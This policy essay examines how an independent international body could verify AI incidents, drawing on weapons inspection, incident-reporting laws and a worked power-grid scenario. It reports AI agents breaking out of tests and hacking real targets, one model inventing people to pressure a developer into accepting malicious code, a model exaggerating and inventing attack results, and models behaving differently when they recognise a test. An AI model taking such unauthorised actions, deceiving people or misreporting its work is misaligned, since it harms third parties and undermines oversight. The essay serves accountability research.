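Outside researchers have to accept a company's terms, but a state attorney general can go to court. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its material about the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), and sued it on November 16.

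According to Xinhua, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, state officials learned of more than 50 incidents that the public had not heard about. METR and Redwood's agreement did not cover whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern.

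The complaint presents one side's case, and the count depends on how each side defines losing control. OpenAI's spokesman said that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That may be true, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two numbers.

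A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. But it is slow, and the attorney general is an elected politician trying to win the case. A settlement could leave much of the evidence unpublished. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and other developers. Neither California nor the Commission could easily get records from a developer in China.

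### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body in the British government's science and technology department, ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises between July 25 and 28, 2026. On the last day, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* attributes 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to press the project's developer to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

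AISI published its findings on August 4, a week after it noticed the problem. It could work quickly because it had run the test and had the transcripts. It also searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

The drawback was that AISI was judging its own conduct. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some safety filters. Cyber Daily reported that AISI had also mistakenly set tasks with no apparent solution, which it admitted had pushed the models towards more extreme methods. AISI therefore had an interest in blaming the model rather than the test, and Anthropic had the opposite interest.

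AISI and Anthropic both investigated the incident further, AISI with public money and Anthropic with its own. In August, AISI was unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed the scenario was fictional, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The agent is more to blame if it knew it was attacking a real person than if it mistook that person for a character in an exercise. In October, AISI published a further analysis of why Mythos 5 had attacked.

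Anthropic said at the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), that it was analysing the incident in depth. It pointed out that the model had been running without cyber safeguards and that the internet access was deliberate, but it called the model's actions unauthorised. Anthropic's and AISI's accounts therefore agree on the main facts. Anthropic acknowledged its model's misconduct and AISI admitted its own mistake, and these admissions are more convincing than anything either said about the other.

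Still, an outsider would be better placed than AISI to judge whether it should have let the models onto the open internet. The WHO team in Wuhan faced a more serious version of this problem, because it had to rely on assurances from the staff of the laboratory under suspicion. AISI at least published its figures, and a second party with opposed interests examined the same events.

An investigator who has the model can rerun an AI incident many times, changing one detail, which can help show what the agent understood. Weapons inspectors can't do this with an attack such as the one on Ghouta. METR and Redwood couldn't do it with the main model at OpenAI because the company had blocked access to it.

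### Anthropic's espionage report

On November 13, 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important points in each attack. Anthropic said it had notified victims and the authorities.

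The report named no victims and gave no technical indicators, such as the internet addresses or files the attackers had used. Security teams normally share these indicators so that others can search their own networks for the same intruders. Researchers, including the British security specialist Kevin Beaumont, complained that the indicators were missing. Without them, outsiders could not test Anthropic's account of the attacks, its estimate of how much the model had done, or its claim that China was responsible.

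Anthropic may have had good reasons for leaving the victims' names and technical details out of its report. Victims often want confidentiality, and the technical details might not have helped much because the attackers mostly used common tools. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, which was unflattering to the company. But readers had to rely on Anthropic to find its own errors. Shortly after publication, it corrected a statement that the attackers had made thousands of requests per second to say that they had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

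Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The White House used the same phrase about Ghouta in 2013 while withholding its satellite data. The break-in at Hugging Face has since made it much more believable that AI agents can carry out most of an attack, but it isn't evidence of who was using Claude in 2025. To check that, an investigator would need to compare Anthropic's records with the victims'.

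### Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was far better at hacking than earlier models. It restricted access to selected organisations, which could use the model to secure their software through a programme called Project Glasswing. The warning resembled a government's claim of an emergency because the company described a danger based on evidence that few others could examine. The warning was also good advertising for the model, though that doesn't make it false.

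Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in Mythos's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The evidence was less clear on how much Mythos improved on earlier models at finding flaws in practice. Defenders can counter a model that is mainly better at exploiting known flaws by installing fixes quickly, but this does not help against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

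A claim about what a model can do should be easier to check than a claim about a past attack, because a tester with access to the model can repeat the measurements, whereas sarin disappears from a survivor's blood. The main difficulty arises when the proof involves software flaws that nobody has fixed yet, since publishing it would help attackers. A national institute can examine such proof in confidence if the developer agrees to share it.

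### The checks in force at the end of 2026

Most outside checks still require an invitation, and few incidents lead to one. METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Some governments now require companies to report incidents. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office since August 2025. A voluntary code gives its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, two days to make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death.

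A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has passed a law with a 72-hour deadline that takes effect on January 1, 2027.

An incident like the one at Hugging Face could fall outside these rules. California's law covers loss of control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The European duty applies to models on the EU market, and the main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

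Even when the rules apply, the company writes the report, and California's emergency services office has no power to inspect the developer to check whether it is complete. By contrast, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to demand documents and access to a model, appoint independent experts to test it, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

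The Commission's powers come closest to an inspector's right of access, but it holds them as the regulator of one market. If a Chinese company's AI agents hacked a hospital in Brazil, the Brazilian government could ask the company for its records, but no international body could make the company hand them over.

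## How an independent verifier of AI incidents could be built

An international body for investigating AI incidents could borrow much of its procedure from weapons inspectors, but its evidence would be far easier to copy and alter than soil or blood samples.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge whether a country's nuclear programme is peaceful. The agency cross-checks what the state reports, what its own inspectors collect, and what it learns elsewhere, for instance from news reports or other governments. Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI.

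Krawec describes three of the tools in detail. An AI version of the IAEA's database of public information gets a high rating for feasibility, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers gets a medium rating. A complete list of the hardware in each data centre gets a low one, because an authority would need the power to demand it. The public database is the easiest of the three to build, but it would give an investigator the least information. It would have recorded OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face break-in but none of the transcripts that explained it.

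### From soil samples to logs

| Task | Weapons inspectors | AI investigators | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve evidence | Sealed soil and blood samples | Copies of the logs and of the model | Someone may have altered the logs first |
| Repeat the test | Split samples for separate laboratories | Separate teams rerun the model | Its behaviour varies from run to run |
| Catch mistakes | Clean control samples | Transcripts with known contents, mixed in unmarked | Analysts may recognise them |
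| Enter the site | Visits to plants and impact sites | Visits to data centres and interviews with staff | Chips look the same whatever they are running |
| Watch between visits | Cameras and seals | Records of power and chip use | A small incident barely shows |

A hash is a short code that shows whether a file has changed. Like a seal, it protects evidence only after someone applies it. Developers could reduce much of the unprotected period by sending a hash of their logs to an outside body every hour, before anyone knows that an incident has happened. The hash reveals practically nothing about the logs' contents, so the company would keep its secrets. An agent that controlled the logging system could still write false entries before the next hash, so investigators would need to compare the developer's logs with those of the victim and of the company that rented out the computers.

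Inspectors would need the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what else matters: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent could use. Even with the right weights, a test using different tools would not recreate the conditions of the incident.

Investigators can rerun an AI agent to learn how it tends to behave, but they need the logs to establish what it did during the incident. Two laboratories that test the same soil should get the same answer, but two teams that rerun the same agent may not, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose an agent attacks a real system in 1% of runs. A team that repeats the situation 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one attack, and needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance.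 If the true rate is one in 1,000, a team that does 300 runs has about a three in four chance of seeing no attacks, yet a company that runs the agent a million times in that situation should expect about 1,000. A model may also behave better if it recognises a test.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as feasible with existing methods, though they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an auditing framework whose strictest level combines short-notice visits, hardware tests and monitoring designed to catch active deception. That level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Inspectors could count a cooperative company's chips, but they could not be confident of catching a company determined to fool them. Interviews with engineers may therefore be more useful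 than the visit itself, provided the company's lawyers are not present and the law protects staff who talk.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as the main check. In their data on 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015, institutions' inspectors used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. Their proposed AI organisation would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud computing use, and send inspectors if it noticed anything unusual. It would also leave governments free to watch each other with satellites and other national means. All ten clauses in their data that protect such surveillance come from two-party treaties, so this would be new for a treaty among many states.

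The design, which came out of a two-day workshop, suits some AI dangers better than others. A secret effort to train a very large model would use enough electricity and chips to stand out, but a few hundred agents that leave a test and attack another company might use no more computing than the test would have.

### What has no equivalent in weapons inspection

Inspectors who measure a country's declared plutonium may notice if some has been diverted, but a similar check would not reveal that a model's weights had been copied, because copying leaves the original intact. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, avoids this problem by controlling chips. States would gather them in declared facilities, where inspectors could confirm that they were present and monitor their use. This would help to show how much computing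 a country was doing, but inspectors could not use a list of chips to identify the model behind an attack on a hospital.

The evidence also belongs to private companies, often to several at once. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, who noted that contracts typically stop a model's developer and the businesses that deploy it from seeing each other's data. After an accident, each side can plausibly blame the other, and nobody has enough information to tell who is right.

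Hiring would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its staff to seven years, which makes hiring harder. A verifier could borrow people from companies or governments, but UNSCOM's use of inspectors on loan from their governments caused trouble in Iraq in the 1990s. Morse and colleagues would keep people with industry ties off the main committee of the UN's scientific panel on AI but allow up to three in each working group. If a verifier did the same, company engineers could explain how a system works without voting on what the system did.

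Inspection methods would also go out of date quickly. The OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely apply because chemical weapons have changed little, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If governments wrote the methods into a treaty, they would have to renegotiate it constantly. They could instead limit the treaty to powers and duties, and let the verifier's scientists revise the methods.

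### The case against an "IAEA for AI"

Sceptics think AI differs too much from what existing bodies inspect for the IAEA to be a useful model. Chemical weapons inspectors can test for sarin, which has no civilian use, but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) adds that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while developers train their models in data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

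The political objection is stronger. Wasil points out that the atomic bombs of the Second World War had made the danger obvious before states founded the IAEA, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI will cause a catastrophe. The United States and China hold about 90% of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers, according to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026). Both can veto any penalty in the Security Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that diplomacy moves more slowly than AI and that the industry could capture the institution meant to oversee it.

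These are good arguments against an agency that would decide which AI systems anyone may build, but they are weaker against one that only investigates incidents. Governments can ask whether an agent sent certain commands to a certain computer without first agreeing on which capabilities are dangerous. But the objection about power applies to both kinds of agency. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, so an investigator that both governments ignored would seldom see a transcript.

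### Common reporting formats

A verifier has to learn of an incident before it can investigate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sets out 29 criteria for describing incidents in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, so that governments can compare reports while keeping their own laws. It also runs a monitor that sorts news stories about AI incidents and hazards. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) found that neither this monitor nor AIAAIC, a hand-compiled database, has explicit fields for how an agent went wrong. Investigators would want those fields most, to judge whether other companies' agents could fail in the same way.

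People also disagree about what counts as an incident. Some definitions require actual harm, others include near misses, and some exclude deliberate misuse of a system that worked as intended. A definition that requires harm would exclude an agent that broke out of a test but failed to breach a well-defended target, although its developer would have just as much to learn as if it had succeeded. The experts The Future Society gathered leaned towards a sensible division in which companies would have to report severe incidents and could report near misses voluntarily.

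A common form makes reports easier to compare, but companies still fill it in themselves. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that under the European Union's AI Act, providers investigate their own incidents, and that no specific rule requires providers of AI systems to report their findings.

### Who could call in the verifier, and what it could demand

Governments could keep for themselves the right to request an investigation, which would respect their sovereignty and keep out frivolous complaints. But no state has been willing to request a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computing to start an inspection automatically, so that nobody has to make an accusation. Automatic triggers would produce false alarms and miss incidents that use little computing. Damage might be a better trigger, for example any death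 or large power cut in which investigators suspect an AI system. Victims should also be able to request an investigation, since a hacked hospital may care more than its government does about finding out what happened.

The next choice is whether companies admit the body by consent or under a legal duty. A body that relies on consent needs no new law and could start within months, and engineers may speak more freely to inspectors the company has invited than to inspectors with a warrant. But a company with something to hide can refuse, or choose which transcripts to show. Some official bodies have the same weakness. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the European Union's scientific panel on AI can raise concerns but has no power of its own to compel access or require action.

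Governments could compromise by passing national laws that require companies to preserve their records and admit an international team. The duty to preserve records should come first, because a later agreement cannot recover deleted logs. Preserving them also costs little and reveals nothing to outsiders.

Companies will also hesitate to report incidents if their reports can be used against them in court. *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts an argument that AI regulators should follow aviation and separate reporting from liability. Victims could fairly object that this would let a company avoid liability by reporting the harm it caused. To address this, the law could exclude only the report itself from evidence and let anyone who sues use the underlying logs.

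### What the verifier would publish

A verifier that established what happened without assigning blame would gain access more easily and make fewer enemies. But the facts of an AI incident often point to a culprit, because the logs may contain the attacker's instructions and account details. If governments forbade the verifier to mention these, it would have to leave out some of its best evidence. They could instead have a second team identify the culprit, as the OPCW's members did for Syria, and accept that some states will refuse to deal with that team.

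Most inquiries use "reasonable grounds" as their standard of proof, which suits a body that cannot search every server. Lawyers like a single standard because everyone knows what it means. Governments deciding how to respond would learn more from a separate probability for each claim, since they may need much less evidence to disconnect a computer than to retaliate against another country.

Full publication lets critics check the verifier's work, but AI transcripts can contain usable methods of attack and customers' private data. The company could ask the verifier to remove specific kinds of information, as long as the verifier made the decision and stated how much it removed. Experts from rival governments could read the removed material in a secure room. The company would prefer investigators to work only on its premises, which protects its secrets but lets it end the investigation by denying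 them access. An encrypted copy of the transcripts in a neutral country would prevent that, but it would be an attractive target for spies.

A compulsory levy on developers could fund the verifier. The companies that create the risk would pay to investigate it, and no single company could withdraw its share, but critics would still say that the industry was paying its own inspectors. Government contributions would avoid that complaint, but the verifier could lose a large donor, as happened to WHO. After the OPCW's experience with Douma, a verifier should clearly include any disagreement in its report, even though the accused will quote it.

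### Four possible models

| Model | Main strength | Main weakness | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty agency, like the IAEA | A legal right to enter | Needs the United States and China | Many years |
| Expert roster, like the Secretary-General's Mechanism | No veto and few permanent staff | Needs consent; many experts work for AI companies | Perhaps a year or two |
| Accident board, as in aviation | Separate from both companies and regulators | Ill suited to deliberate attacks | A few years, country by country |
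| Network of national AI institutes | Staff and some access already exist | Institutes belong to governments | Months |

The most ambitious proposals are for a treaty agency. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a plan for the United States and China to start negotiating an International Artificial Intelligence Agency at once and establish it by 2028. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 mechanisms for checking whether countries obey limits on research, some of which would use inspectors employed by a new authority. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* notes that states' ability to agree at all may depend on their ability to check each other. An incident investigator would need to start work before states reach such an agreement.

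The General Assembly could create a roster of experts by majority vote, as it did for chemical and biological weapons in 1987. The experts would have to train together regularly, which the UN has struggled to arrange even for its existing roster.

Accident boards have the best record of learning from failures. *Beyond Training* argues that aviation must keep airlines, regulators and investigators separate, because otherwise airlines would suppress reports and regulators would politicise them. Boards can also establish the facts of an attack. After a missile destroyed a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine in 2014, the Dutch Safety Board identified the weapon and left the question of who fired it to criminal investigators.

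A network of national institutes could start soonest, because one already exists to develop shared testing methods. But The Future Society reports that governments designed these institutes to give technical advice, and that companies might stop granting them voluntary access if the institutes became enforcers. An institute would also be a poor judge of a claim made by its own government. The network could reduce this problem by assigning each case to institutes from countries with no stake in it, much as the OPCW chooses its laboratories.

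The network and the roster complement each other. Institutes could preserve and rerun models while people from the roster visited sites and interviewed witnesses, and both could follow an accident board's rules on independence. Their findings would carry less weight than a treaty agency's, but governments could set up this arrangement before the next serious incident.

Private testers could help too. Connecticut plans to approve up to five independent organisations between 2027 and 2030 to assess whether AI models meet safety standards, according to *The Law of Stop*. These organisations would not investigate incidents, but a verifier could give the best of them the job that accredited laboratories do for the OPCW.

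### A worked example: an attack on the power grid

Suppose half a country loses power. The next morning, the prime minister says that a foreign AI system attacked the grid, and asks parliament for 90 days of emergency powers to seize computers, block foreign online services and detain suspects. The prime minister is making four claims, each of which depends on the one before.

| Claim | After one day | After three days | After a month |
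|---|---|---|---|
| An outage occurred | Certain | Exact extent and timing | Full sequence of failures |
| Software caused it | Engineers may know whether switches opened without a physical fault | Copies of the control computers may show unauthorised commands | Probably settled, unless the attacker erased the records |
| An AI system acted | Suspicion at most | A strong lead if a developer's logs contain the same commands | Probable if logs and reruns agree; perhaps unknowable if the attacker ran a downloaded model |
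| Someone directed it | Almost nothing | Instructions to the agent, if the developer finds them | Perhaps who held the account, but often not who was behind them |

Customers and neighbouring grids can confirm an outage within minutes, but establishing its cause can take much longer. After Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, the Spanish grid operator provisionally ruled out a cyberattack the next day. The government kept the possibility open for 50 days before reporting that it had found no sign of one. In Ukraine in December 2015, by contrast, grid staff knew at once that they were under attack because they watched a cursor move across the screen and open the switches.

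The third claim is difficult to verify because people can carry out such an attack without an AI agent, as they did in Ukraine. A switch receives the same command from a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent. Speed proves little, since ordinary programs are fast too. Investigators would look for an agent's reasoning in a developer's logs and match its commands, to the second, with the grid's records. The Future Society's experts noted that after AI incidents, investigators often cannot tell which system was involved or how someone had modified it. If the attacker had downloaded a model and run it on private machines, no developer would have a log.

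Even a perfect match would not show that a foreign government gave the order. The agent might have escaped from a test, as in the Hugging Face incident, or misunderstood a harmless task. Or a criminal might have used a stolen account.

A chain of claims is also less likely to be true than it sounds. Suppose that after three days investigators are sure the outage happened and think there is a 70% chance that malicious software caused it. If malicious software was the cause, they see a 50% chance that an AI system acted, and if an AI system acted, a 60% chance that someone directed it. The chance that the prime minister's whole account is right is then only 21% (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6).

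Parliament doesn't have to wait a month to act. Engineers need immediate authority to disconnect control systems and ration electricity, and the first claim is enough to justify most of that. Blocking online services makes sense only if the later claims are true. Parliament could grant the urgent powers for a week, then extend or add to them as the verifier reports on each claim. The risk of a second attack in the meantime is a good reason to approve defensive measures generously, but it does little to justify detaining people when the cause may have been a failed transformer.

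For the verifier to be useful in the first three days, governments and companies would have to prepare. The grid operator and the developers would need to keep their logs long enough for inspectors to examine them, and each would need someone on call at night. Wasil suggests the IAEA's emergency centre, which shares information during nuclear accidents, as a model for AI. The government would also have to let outsiders see the grid's control records. A government that refused would be asking for extraordinary powers while withholding the evidence for them, though it might have honest security reasons for wanting to show as little as possible.

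### Where governments and companies stand

In May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member. According to The Star's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China* (2026), he compared the proposed body to the IAEA and suggested building it by linking the American government's AI testing centre with institutes abroad. White House officials had previously indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

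Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, developed the idea in July, proposing a forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and share the technology with countries and companies that follow the rules. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has argued for something closer to the American aviation regulator, with stricter rules. It is encouraging that companies are asking for oversight, but they have mostly described a body that sets standards and tests models, which would be more comfortable for them than one that can demand their logs after an accident.

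China is building its own organisation. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July. The United States has kept its checks voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. In September, Trump and a group of executives signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

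The UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI published its first report in July. The report called for stronger independent evaluation and noted that AI companies still run many safety assessments themselves. The panel can't inspect anyone, and its chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise its evidence. Their caution is reasonable for a scientific body, but it means someone else has to propose a verifier.

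The Paris Call of November 9 came closer. Its signatories committed in general terms to information sharing and early warning, but on serious cyber incidents and failures to control AI, they only recognised the value of sharing timely information and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to decline. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not include verification among the areas that need immediate results, though the word appears in the version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). That version lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026)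 reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also called for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. He did not ask the Council to create an inspectorate. His term ends on December 31, 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to the deadline.
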